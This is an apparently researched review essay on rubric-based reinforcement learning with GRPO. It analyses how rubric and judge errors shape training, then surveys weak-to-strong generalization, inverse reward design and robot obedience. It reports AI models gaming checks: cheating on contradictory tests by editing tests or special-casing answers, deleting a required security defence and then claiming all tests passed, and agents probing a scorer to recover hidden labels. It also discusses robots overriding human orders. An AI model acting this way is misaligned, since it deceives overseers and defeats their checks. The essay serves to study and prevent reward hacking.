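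| | Wrong verdict | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the fault | Detected it but complied | Detected and corrected it |
| Reports nothing | Missed it | Overruled it silently, or got lucky |

A judge should get credit only if it names the rubric's actual fault, because otherwise it could score well by flagging every rubric. With 1,000 faulty rubrics, the estimated detection rate would be accurate to within about three percentage points.

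Asking a judge outright whether its rubric is wrong also has problems. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 assessed whether criteria were broadly applicable. All three agreed on 69.8% of the criteria. They unanimously approved 64.2% of those written by AI and 42.8% of those written by people. A broadly applicable criterion can still be wrong, and a human criterion may be narrow because the case calls for it. A judge that prefers general criteria could approve a small model's vague rubric and object to an expert's precise one, so the expert rubrics in the test matter as much as the faulty ones.

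If large judges detect faults in a rubric only when asked, asking them would take few extra calls. In the pipeline of Gunjal and colleagues, one rubric can lead to about 120 separate checks, so one question about the rubric beforehand would add less than 1% to the number of calls.

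## Which rubric errors does training cancel, and which does it enlarge?

GRPO learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt, so the damage from a faulty criterion that the judge misses depends on whether it changes how those answers compare. Even an absurd criterion can be harmless if every answer fails it. Lasting damage can come from a reasonable-looking criterion that slightly favours the wrong answers on thousands of prompts.

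### Criteria that drop out of the calculation

GRPO converts each answer's score r into an advantage,

A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ is the average score in the group and σ is the standard deviation.

Suppose a rubric has total weight W and the writer adds a useless criterion of weight v. If every answer fails it, each score becomes Wr/(W + v). If every answer passes it, each score becomes (Wr + v)/(W + v). Both have the form ar + b, with a = W/(W + v). The average becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation becomes aσ, so the new advantage is

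(ar + b − aμ − b) / aσ = (r − μ) / σ

which is the old one. The table shows this for four answers, P to S, and a rubric whose total weight is 10. The added criterion also has weight 10, so it makes up half of the new rubric.

| Rubric | Scores of P, Q, R, S | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| With a criterion all four fail | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
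| With a criterion all four pass | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| With a criterion only S passes | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.17, −0.51, −1.18, 1.52 |

If S really is the worst answer, the last row shows the effect of a reversed criterion. If instead S is the only answer without invented facts, and the new criterion forbids inventing them, the last row is the correct ranking and the first row shows what the policy learns when the writer omits that criterion.

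The useless criterion's effect cancels only in versions of GRPO that divide by the standard deviation (σ). In versions that don't, the criterion halves the update (P gets +0.15 instead of +0.3). The policy still learns in the same direction, but a prompt with a padded rubric affects training less than one with a short rubric. Versions that divide often add a small constant to σ, as in the formula in *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), so the cancellation is slightly inexact when scores are nearly tied.

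Cancellation fails completely when a single criterion can set the whole reward to zero. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images, using rubrics that mark each criterion as essential or additional. An answer that fails any essential criterion gets a reward of zero. If the rubric writer marks an impossible criterion as essential, every answer scores zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, however good the other criteria are.

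Selecting difficult prompts can make impossible essential criteria more common in the training data. Yu and colleagues kept only prompts where at least one of eight trial answers got no credit on an essential criterion, which left 9,551 of the 38,870 prompts in one dataset. A prompt with an impossible essential criterion always passes this filter. If 2% of the original prompts had one, they would make up about 8% of the filtered set. Several frontier models drafted the rubrics in this experiment, so impossible criteria may have been rare, but a small model would probably write them more often.

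### When a harmless criterion starts to matter

A useless criterion cancels out only if every answer in the group gets the same verdict on it. In the security reports of Asgari and colleagues, model-written checks required advice the task hadn't asked for, such as disabling anonymous access. A policy that never gives this advice would learn nothing from the check. But if one answer in a group of 16 includes it, GRPO rewards that answer. When the answers are otherwise tied, the rewarded answer's advantage is √15, or about 3.9, however small the criterion's weight, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the weight.

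Such ties become more common as training goes on, because good criteria also cancel once every answer satisfies them. *ConRub-Med* (2026) reports a medical training run in which the share of groups whose answers all had exactly the same score rose from 2.8% in the first pass through the data to 7.7% in the third. By then, 85% of these ties were at full marks. *RuACT* (2026) identifies 1,954 criteria that were already saturated before training and so could contribute little to it. As the good criteria cancel, a faulty one that still gives the answers different scores determines more of what the policy learns.

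A lenient judge can also make a criterion that no answer satisfies affect training. If the judge wrongly passes each answer 10% of the time, all 16 answers fail together and cancel the criterion in only 19% of groups. Random false passes only add noise, but if the judge tends to pass answers that mention the right topic, the policy can learn to mention it.

The seven rubric errors described earlier therefore have different effects on training.

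| Error | Effect under GRPO with a weighted sum |
|---|---|
| Criterion that separates nothing | Cancels |
| Unfair criterion | Cancels until some answers meet it, then rewards them |
| False fact | Cancels if no answer repeats it, otherwise rewards those that do |
| Uncheckable criterion | Adds noise, or a bias if the judge's guesses favour one kind of answer |
| Duplicate | Gives the repeated criterion more influence wherever answers differ on it |
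| Reversed preference | Rewards the worse answer, if the judge applies the criterion as written |
| Missing criterion | Lets the missing quality decline without penalty |

The condition on reversed preferences matters because some judges, such as the 7B one in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, barely respond to a criterion's wording.

### Errors that average out and errors that add up

Training combines updates from thousands of prompts, so the direction of each error matters as well as its size. Suppose 10,000 prompts each have one faulty criterion that pushes the policy towards longer or shorter answers by one unit. If the directions are random, the pushes mostly cancel, and the typical net push is √10,000 = 100 units. If 60% of the criteria favour longer answers, the net push is 6,000 − 4,000 = 2,000 units, and if 51% do, it is 200.

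The errors that average out tend to be specific to one prompt, such as a wrong dose in a medical rubric or a wrong date in a history rubric. They still slow learning, and a policy that sees the same prompts many times may memorise some of these errors. The errors that add up come from the rubric writer's habits, such as always rewarding coverage or never penalising made-up facts. When one model writes every rubric, its habits affect all of them, and adding more prompts won't reduce the effect.

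Yu and colleagues make a similar point about judges. A judge's mistakes in applying the rubric only add noise when it grades a fixed set of answers, but during training, any systematic mistake gives the model an incentive to produce answers that the judge wrongly favors.

Spreading errors randomly across prompts doesn't reduce their total harm if they all push training in the same direction. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examines models trained on factual questions by judges that had no reference answers and rejected some right answers. For any one judge, most of the others also rejected 61% to 88% of the right answers it rejected. After training, the models refused to answer about 25.5 questions per 100 even though they knew the answer. Models trained with random rejections did so for 26.6 per 100, at the same overall rate of refusal. The random rejections did as much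 total harm, presumably because each one made refusing look safer, whichever question it affected.

### What happens to a quality that no criterion covers

When a rubric omits a quality, training may reduce that quality if it competes with the ones that earn points. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that covers only some of them. The person is better off when any attribute rises, but resources are limited, so beyond a certain point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The machine keeps improving its objective for as long as it can.

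Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the machine could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources on an included one.

That isn't always a disaster, since the lowest value might be tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which it is a disaster. First, for any level of wellbeing, the states that are both achievable and at least that good must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The person's wellbeing then eventually falls below any chosen level, whichever attributes the objective covers.

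Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The total value is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, but the objective includes only the first two. If the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, the total is 16. As the system shifts resources to the first two, the total rises to 20 when all four equal 5, then falls to about 14 when the first two reach 7.1 and the others reach zero. Someone who checked halfway through would conclude that the objective was working well.

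A policy trained to summarize reports might also improve at first and then get worse if its rubric rewards coverage but not accuracy or brevity. Early in training, covering more of the report makes a thin summary better. Later, each extra point takes up the reader's time and adds another claim that could be wrong.

The theorem describes where unlimited optimisation leads, and a training run stops long before that. Accuracy and coverage also don't always compete, since a policy can learn habits that improve both. Many GRPO runs penalise the policy for drifting from its starting point, which partly protects qualities the rubric omits. In the theorem's model, the harm disappears if the machine has to keep the omitted attributes constant. The person can also avoid the harm by updating the objective often enough, which for a rubric means revising the criteria during training.

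### What a policy learns from a lenient judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated errors by the judge from errors in the rubric. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. For each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and another a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

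A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but only to check the results. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% of criteria in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share, by weight, of the criteria credited by the training judge since the previous check that all three panel members rejected. They called this share the exploitation rate.

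| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Near the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the newly credited weight went to criteria the whole panel considered unmet. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern when trained on the medical prompts with GPT-4o mini. Their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

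Part of this rise could occur without the policy learning to exploit anything. The policy writes new answers at each check, so an unreliable judge will newly credit some criteria by chance. As real improvement slows, these accidental credits make up a larger share of new credits. But other evidence shows that the policy got worse late in training. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising.

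The policy's score declined similarly on HealthBench. With the weak judge, it rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing 19% of its gain (the paper gives 25%, which doesn't match its scores). With the strong judge, it ended at 0.316. The weak judge therefore reduced the policy's improvement, but the policy kept most of it.

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to describe why the training judge had been wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model to sort the descriptions. In 36.0% of cases, the judge had counted a multi-part criterion as met when only part of it was. In 34.6%, it had treated something unstated as stated. In the other 29.4%, it had accepted something too loosely related, such as the right topic in place of the required claim. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three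 types were almost the same.

The writer could have prevented some of these errors by splitting criteria. In 32.9% of all cases, the criterion contained two requirements and the judge passed a response that met only one. A writer that habitually combines requirements gives the policy the same shortcut on every prompt.

### Detecting the decline from the policy itself

Checking every criterion with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs only the policy and its rubrics. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how likely the same policy would be to write those answers with the rubric hidden. The self-internalization gap is

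Δ = average of [log p(answer | prompt) − log p(answer | prompt, rubric)]

with each log-probability averaged over the tokens in the answer. If the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means that the policy already writes as it would if it could see the criteria.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. It was also a good signal for when to stop training with the weak judge. Across the three policy sizes, stopping when the gap was closest to zero left the panel score at most 0.13% below its best, while stopping when the training judge's score peaked left it between 0.45% and 1.81% below. Both losses are small, so for a short run the gap may be mainly useful as a warning.

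The gap works because the policy could follow a rubric much better than it could anticipate one. When the untrained 7B policy saw the medical criteria, the panel gave it 0.75. In the run with the weak judge, the trained policy never scored more than about half that without seeing them. The gap therefore measures how far the policy has absorbed the rubric, whether or not the rubric is good. If the criteria reward padding, the gap will close as the policy learns to pad.

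### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

Using a strong judge did not fix the rubrics' omissions. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B and the untrained policy. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it did not. *Checking the Checkers* cites this disagreement. The self-internalization gap had nevertheless kept closing until the end of this run.

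The panel members also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. Conciseness fell most, as the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Overall quality fell less with the strong judge than with the weak one. In medicine, it fell by 0.95 points compared with 2.26 (these two figures come from a slightly different comparison than the one in the table), and in science by 0.31 compared with 1.65. Even in the best case, the science run with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version.

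The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward including things. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to content, disclaimers or formatting that should be present, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Writers can easily list the facts that belong in an answer, but not all the ways it could be misleading or bloated.

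But the panel in the rubric-free comparison had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Judges with other instructions might have objected less to the long answers. The longer answers contained more false claims, but for a given prompt, the number of inclusion criteria an answer satisfied had almost no correlation with the share of its claims that were false. The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims, rather than because each claim was less reliable. A reader who wants a short, reliable answer is still worse off.

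Inclusion criteria and lower quality occurred together in these results, but the results don't prove that one caused the other. ConRub-Med tests the cause more directly by comparing two ways of scoring under the same type of rubric. With pass-or-fail scoring, an answer gains credit for mentioning what a criterion asks for and loses nothing for getting it wrong. The alternative subtracts credit for incorrect content. Pass-or-fail scoring gave higher rewards in training (0.780–0.802 compared with 0.751–0.753) but a lower average on medical tests (49.3 compared with 51.5). This modest difference would be expected if rewarding mentions encourages padding.

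### Copying as a way to score well

Simple criteria can have a more drastic effect. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) studied models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Some judges rate such answers without a reference answer, for instance by checking whether the documents support each claim. Nagori trained policies on easily computed, word-based measures of the qualities these judges score, and the policies learned to copy the documents.

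Policies trained this way averaged 0.21 accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, compared with 0.51 for the untrained model. These figures count only answers that the policy states itself. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.74). Accuracy fell when copied text replaced the answer, but when a policy answered before copying, its answer was still there, followed by a lot of clutter.

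The judges that these measures imitate would have rated the copied text highly faithful, since a document always supports its own sentences. *Copying Is Not Grounding* reports the same shortcut when the training reward is the share of an answer's sentences that the documents support. A supported sentence counts the same toward this reward whether the policy wrote it or copied it.

Nagori also found that a penalty on badly formatted output, meant to prevent gaming, raised the copying rate to 0.99, compared with 0.27 when the output was only cleaned up. Copying text was apparently an easy way to avoid the penalty.

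### What carries over to small writers

Neither study varied the size of the model writing the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues changed the judge and the policy but used the same rubric collection throughout. Nagori used fixed formulas rather than model-written criteria. Their results show what happens when models train on incomplete criteria, but not whether a 4B model writes more harmful criteria than a frontier model.

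GRPO's arithmetic is the same whoever writes the rubric, and it suggests that some of a small model's errors matter more than others. A small model probably gets more facts wrong, but many of those mistakes will affect only one prompt and won't push the policy in a common direction, so they may partly average out. This could help explain why, in the medical experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a policy trained with a 7B model's rubrics did almost as well as one trained with a 72B model's.

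A small writer's consistent errors are more dangerous. If the writer leaves out unstated requirements on every prompt, such as asking for the missing interest rate in the RubricBench example, the policy will learn to answer without asking. The writer may also rely more on inclusion criteria, which are easier to think of, although no experiment described here measures that. It could also repeatedly make the same sign error, as Qwen3-14B did when it gave negative points to good behaviour.

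The tests used to compare writers may miss some of this damage. Gunjal and colleagues scored their policies on HealthBench, where 76.1% of the rubric weight also rewards including things. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical policy with the strong judge, its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.316, but the panel's rubric-free rating of the overall quality of its HealthBench answers fell from 4.64 to 4.41. Some of the gain from a 7B writer's rubrics could likewise reflect fuller answers that readers wouldn't prefer. Rubric-free comparisons of the policies trained on each writer's rubrics would show how much.

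## Will a stronger policy correct a weak specification?

GRPO's arithmetic suggests that a policy learns whatever its rubric rewards. A policy much more capable than the rubric's writer might do better, because it may know what makes a good summary even if the writer doesn't. The hopeful argument has three premises:

1. A model trained on a huge amount of human writing already knows roughly what people want from a summary, including that it shouldn't invent risks.
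2. A weak specification is right often enough to point at that knowledge. Most of what it rewards, such as stating revenue, is also what a good summary does.
3. Training brings out what the model knows about good summaries, and not just the literal content of the specification.

If all three hold, a small writer doesn't need to list every requirement.

The opposing argument is consistent with the first two premises. On this view, training makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever the reason for their score. Where the rubric differs from what people want, some bad answers outscore good ones, and a stronger policy is better at finding them. A faulty rubric would therefore harm a strong policy more than a weak one.

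### Strong students and weak labels

The best-known evidence for the hopeful argument comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023). To study how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves, the researchers used weak models to supervise strong ones. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation in its initial training as the smallest.

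Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here "student" is the accuracy of the large model trained on the weak labels, and "ceiling" is its accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 60%.

| Task | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|
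| 22 language tasks, such as science questions and ethical judgments | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

The stronger students almost always outperformed their weaker supervisors, even though they were trained to copy the supervisors' faulty labels. But the results were worst for predicting which answer people prefer, the task closest to what a rubric is for.

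Burns and colleagues also found a way to help the student trust itself. They trained it towards a mixture of the weak label and its own prediction, rounded to yes or no:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's rounded prediction

Suppose α, the weight on the student's own prediction, is 0.75. If the weak label gives an answer a 20% chance of being correct and the student predicts that it is correct, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, which is close to the student's prediction. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, training on such targets raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, or hurt, when the two models were close in size.

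Without this change, students copied some errors, especially when they were much larger than the supervisor and trained for too long. On preference prediction, their accuracy often rose and then fell before they had finished one pass through the data. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, which supports the hopeful argument. However, this may be because the students found a weak model's mistakes hard to predict. When Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's verdict to each question, which made it trivial to copy, the average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

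### What later work changed

Later theory helps explain when a student can beat its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier work: the student has greater capacity, its training discourages it from fitting every detail, or training stops before it learns all the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) identifies a poor teacher and too much training on the teacher's labels as the main limits.

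The most accurate teacher isn't always the best one. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows mathematically that a student filters out some of a teacher's errors, so a teacher's value depends on which errors remain. The same probably applies to rubric writers.

In reinforcement learning, how a weak model guides a stronger one also matters. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) points out that a student trained to match a weak teacher's word-by-word probabilities would, if it learned perfectly, become the weak teacher or something derived from it. The proposed method instead uses how the weak model changed during its own training to adjust how strongly the student responds to a separate reward. This should help if a program can check the answers, but if the reward comes from a weak model's rubric, it reintroduces that model's errors.

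The largest reported gain comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic asked AI agents to find better training methods. A supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters trained a student with 4 billion to predict preferences between chat answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

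The agents' best method also worked on maths and coding problems. But when Wen and colleagues tried another top method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems, it added only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew. Even so, a near-perfect PGR for a 4B student isn't good evidence that a frontier policy would correct its supervisor.

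The same experiment also supports the opposing argument. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some tried many random seeds and kept the one with the highest score. Others changed one prediction at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct test label. The researchers had not expected either trick.

### Why wrong criteria are harder to correct than wrong labels

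These experiments used labels, and errors in labels are easier to average out than errors in criteria. Suppose a small model compares 25 pairs of summaries, and one summary in each pair invents a risk. The model prefers the accurate summary 70% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. There is about a 98% chance that most of its labels favour the accurate summaries, so a student that generalises from them will probably learn to prefer accuracy.

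Now suppose the small model writes a rubric for each task instead, and it always includes "names two risks" but never a criterion about invented facts. If each accurate summary names only one risk, all 25 comparisons favour the summary that invents a second, and adding more comparisons like these gives the policy more evidence for the wrong pattern.

Burns and colleagues tested this difference on science questions, using sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of error. When they flipped labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the errors came from a simpler model that the student could reproduce exactly, the student barely improved on them. In another test, they flipped the labels of the longest examples, and students learned this error much faster than a weak model's ordinary mistakes.

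So the important question is whether the errors follow a rule, and a wrong criterion is a rule from the start.

Labels can also carry a degree of confidence. A weak model can assign only a 55% probability that one summary is better than another, and the student can learn less from that example. A criterion is usually answered yes or no and has a fixed weight, however unsure its writer was. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites evidence that confidently wrong labels can entirely destabilise a student's learning when it faces data unlike its training data.

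The biggest difference may be that labels stop influencing the student once it has learned from them, so it must rely on its own knowledge for new examples, whereas under GRPO the judge keeps applying the same criteria to the policy's new answers. A policy that correctly infers what the user wants and writes an accurate summary with one risk will lose points for it every time. Burns and colleagues didn't study this step and list reinforcement learning against a model trained on weak labels as an open problem. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all learned to exploit a lenient judge, so greater size gave no obvious protection.

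### Treating a rubric as evidence

An agent could avoid this problem if it aimed to do what the designer intended rather than maximise the stated reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows how such an agent might reason. In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. The training map has no lava, so the engineer doesn't think to penalise it. A robot that follows the reward literally may later drive straight through lava.

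Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on a map without any, so the robot can't conclude that she doesn't mind lava. By Bayes' rule,

P(intended reward | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | intended reward) × P(intended reward)

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to choose a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. The robot then chooses a route that is acceptable even under the worst plausible reward, so it goes around the lava. In simulations, this robot entered lava much less often than one that followed the stated reward literally.

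The same reasoning applies to a rubric with no criterion about invented facts. Suppose 95% of users mind invented facts, and the writer never includes the criterion for a user who doesn't. How strongly its absence suggests that the user doesn't mind then depends on how often the writer includes it for users who do.

| How often the writer omits the criterion when the user minds | Probability that the user minds, given the omission |
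|---|---|
| Always, because it never considers invented facts | 95% |
| 60% of the time | 92% |
| 2% of the time | 28% |

For the second row, the probability that the user minds is 0.95 × 0.6 / (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.57/0.62, or 92%, which gives odds of 11.4 to 1. A 60% miss rate is realistic, since the models in RubricBench missed between 46% and 74% of the experts' criteria. At these odds, inventing a second risk would be worthwhile only if it helped an indifferent user more than 11.4 times as much as it harmed one who minds.

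A policy would therefore need an accurate estimate of how reliable the writer is. If it treated a careless small model as a careful expert, it would use the last row and wrongly infer that the user probably doesn't mind.

Ordinary GRPO doesn't encourage this inference, because it rewards the invented risk either way. A model that reads the rubric could make the inference, and C2's critical judge does something similar when it rejects a misleading rubric.

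Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. The method also requires the robot to have considered something close to the true reward, and its model of the designer doesn't allow for systematic bias, such as that of a small writer that habitually omits the same criterion.

### When overriding a criterion backfires

An agent that infers what people want will sometimes disobey their orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) works out when this helps. In their model, a person knows the true reward but sometimes gives mistaken orders. The robot learns about the reward from the person's orders, then decides whether to obey.

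"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best policy never does worse on average than blind obedience, and does better whenever the person isn't perfectly rational. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot eventually gains by deciding for itself, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants. This suggests that a strong policy could make up for a weak writer, provided that the policy understands the task.

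The result can reverse if the robot's features leave out something the person cares about. In simulations, a robot with missing features could do worse than a blindly obedient one, and it disobeyed too often. Adding irrelevant features was much safer, and the robot still ended up outperforming a blindly obedient one.

The sodium bicarbonate rubric described earlier shows how this could go wrong. Its criterion is sound, but a policy that had learned the usual formula and not the danger of correcting acidosis too quickly could treat the rubric's lower dose as an error and recommend the larger one, which could hurt a patient.

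Milli and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a robot is missing something. The robot obeys for an initial period and records how often the estimate it forms after a single order would have led it to follow that order. If its estimate often disagrees with the order, the robot is probably missing something and should keep obeying. Similarly, if a policy often disagrees with a writer's criteria, the policy could lack information or the writer could be bad. The number of disagreements alone isn't enough to tell which, but expert rubrics for a few of the tasks could help.

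### What models do when the tests contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) examines what capable models do with a specification they could recognise as wrong. The researchers took programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written description, for example by requiring a function that identifies prime numbers to reject 7. They told models to follow the description and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so a model could pass only by cheating.

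GPT-5 cheated on 76% of realistic software tasks in which one expected value was wrong, but on only 2.9% of short programming problems with the same kind of error. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a test and returned its expected answer. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

GPT-5 cheated much less when it had stricter instructions or could flag a task for a human. On short problems with two contradictory tests, it cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest ones. On software tasks with the same kind of contradiction, it cheated 54% of the time even under strict instructions. That rate fell to 9% when Zhong and colleagues let the model end a task by flagging it for a human. The same option lowered o3's rate from 49% to 12% but reduced Claude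 Opus 4.1's much less.

Newer models haven't solved the problem. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 81% of software tasks with contradictory tests. In one case, an agent deleted a defence against session hijacking that it had been told to keep, because a faulty test required the change. It then reported that all the tests passed.

Biyani and Dvijotham also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether each task contradicted its tests. Based on the majority of five verdicts per task, it found 60.2% of the contradictions. If the cheating rate covers the same tasks, then on at least 41% of the tasks the model cheated even though it could recognise the contradiction when asked. This failure to act on relevant knowledge is a serious problem for the third premise of the hopeful argument. Some of the misses are understandable, because about 15% of the altered tests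 concerned behaviour that the description never mentioned.

SpecGuard, the paper's own method, has a model write a formal version of the task before it sees the tests, then uses a proof checker to look for a contradiction. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it wrongly cleared only 8.1% of the faulty tasks. It found contradictions in 57.0%, slightly fewer than the judge, and was inconclusive on the remaining 34.9%. Its advantage with this model therefore came from marking faulty tasks as inconclusive instead of clearing them.

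False alarms could also make reports hard to use. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of sound tasks. If 100 of 10,000 tasks were faulty, it would flag about 60 of those and 228 sound ones, so only about one report in five would be right.

Other experiments suggest that stronger models are better at finding ways to cheat. *CheatBench* (2026) plants clues that an agent can use to cheat. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of these clues than newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, and acted on fewer of those they found. In *ProgramBench* (2026), models with internet access had to rebuild programs and were told not to cheat. Judges flagged cheating, mostly looking up the source code, on 20–36% of tasks for three stronger models and 1% for GPT-5 mini. Capability isn't the only factor, though, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 was flagged more often than the stronger Opus 4.6 (36% compared with 21%).

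None of these experiments trained a policy on a small model's rubric, and a contradiction is easier to spot than a missing criterion. Their models could also see the tests or search for clues, whereas a policy in training usually can't see its rubric and has to learn from its scores what the rubric rewards. A direct test would train policies of several sizes on the same faulty rubrics and compare how much the quality of their answers improved or declined.

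The success of the flagging option suggests that developers could let a policy see its rubric and report faults during training. But if three answers exploit a faulty rubric and score 1.0, while a fourth reports the fault and scores zero, the report falls below the group's average of 0.75, and GRPO would train the policy to stop reporting faults. To prevent this, the developer would need to set flagged prompts aside for review and keep their scores out of training.

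## How can a rubric be tested and repaired?

When a policy or a judge flags a rubric, someone has to work out what is wrong with it. Models are bad at finding the problem by reading the rubric. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a model add a plausible but harmful criterion to standard rubrics from three benchmarks. Two models then tried to pick the better rubric, either by reading both versions or by comparing answers written to fit each one.

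| Model and method | RubricBench | HealthBench | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads the rubrics | 72% | 40% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compares answers | 84% | 91% | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, reads the rubrics | 36% | 15% | 34% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compares answers | 77% | 76% | 65% |

In five of the six cases, a model that read the rubrics did worse than chance, probably because the extra criterion made the worse rubric look more thorough. Comparing answers worked much better every time. Many faults show up only when someone uses the rubric to score different answers.

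Label-consistency filtering also applies a rubric to answers, but it uses a single pair and checks only that the right answer scores higher. To repair a rubric, a developer also needs to know which criterion to change.

### Comparing varied attempts

RubricCraft, the Microsoft system built by Hasanbeig and colleagues, works in a loop:

1. Several models attempt the task. Their attempts should vary, because criteria that every attempt passes or fails reveal little.
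2. A judge grades every attempt on every criterion and cites its evidence, which produces a grid of verdicts.
3. An analyser looks for faults in the grid, such as a criterion that good attempts fail, or a difference between attempts that no criterion covers.
4. A fixer edits the faulty criteria, and the judge grades again. The loop ends when most attempts reveal no fault and any fault that remains would change the grade by less than 0.8 points out of 4.

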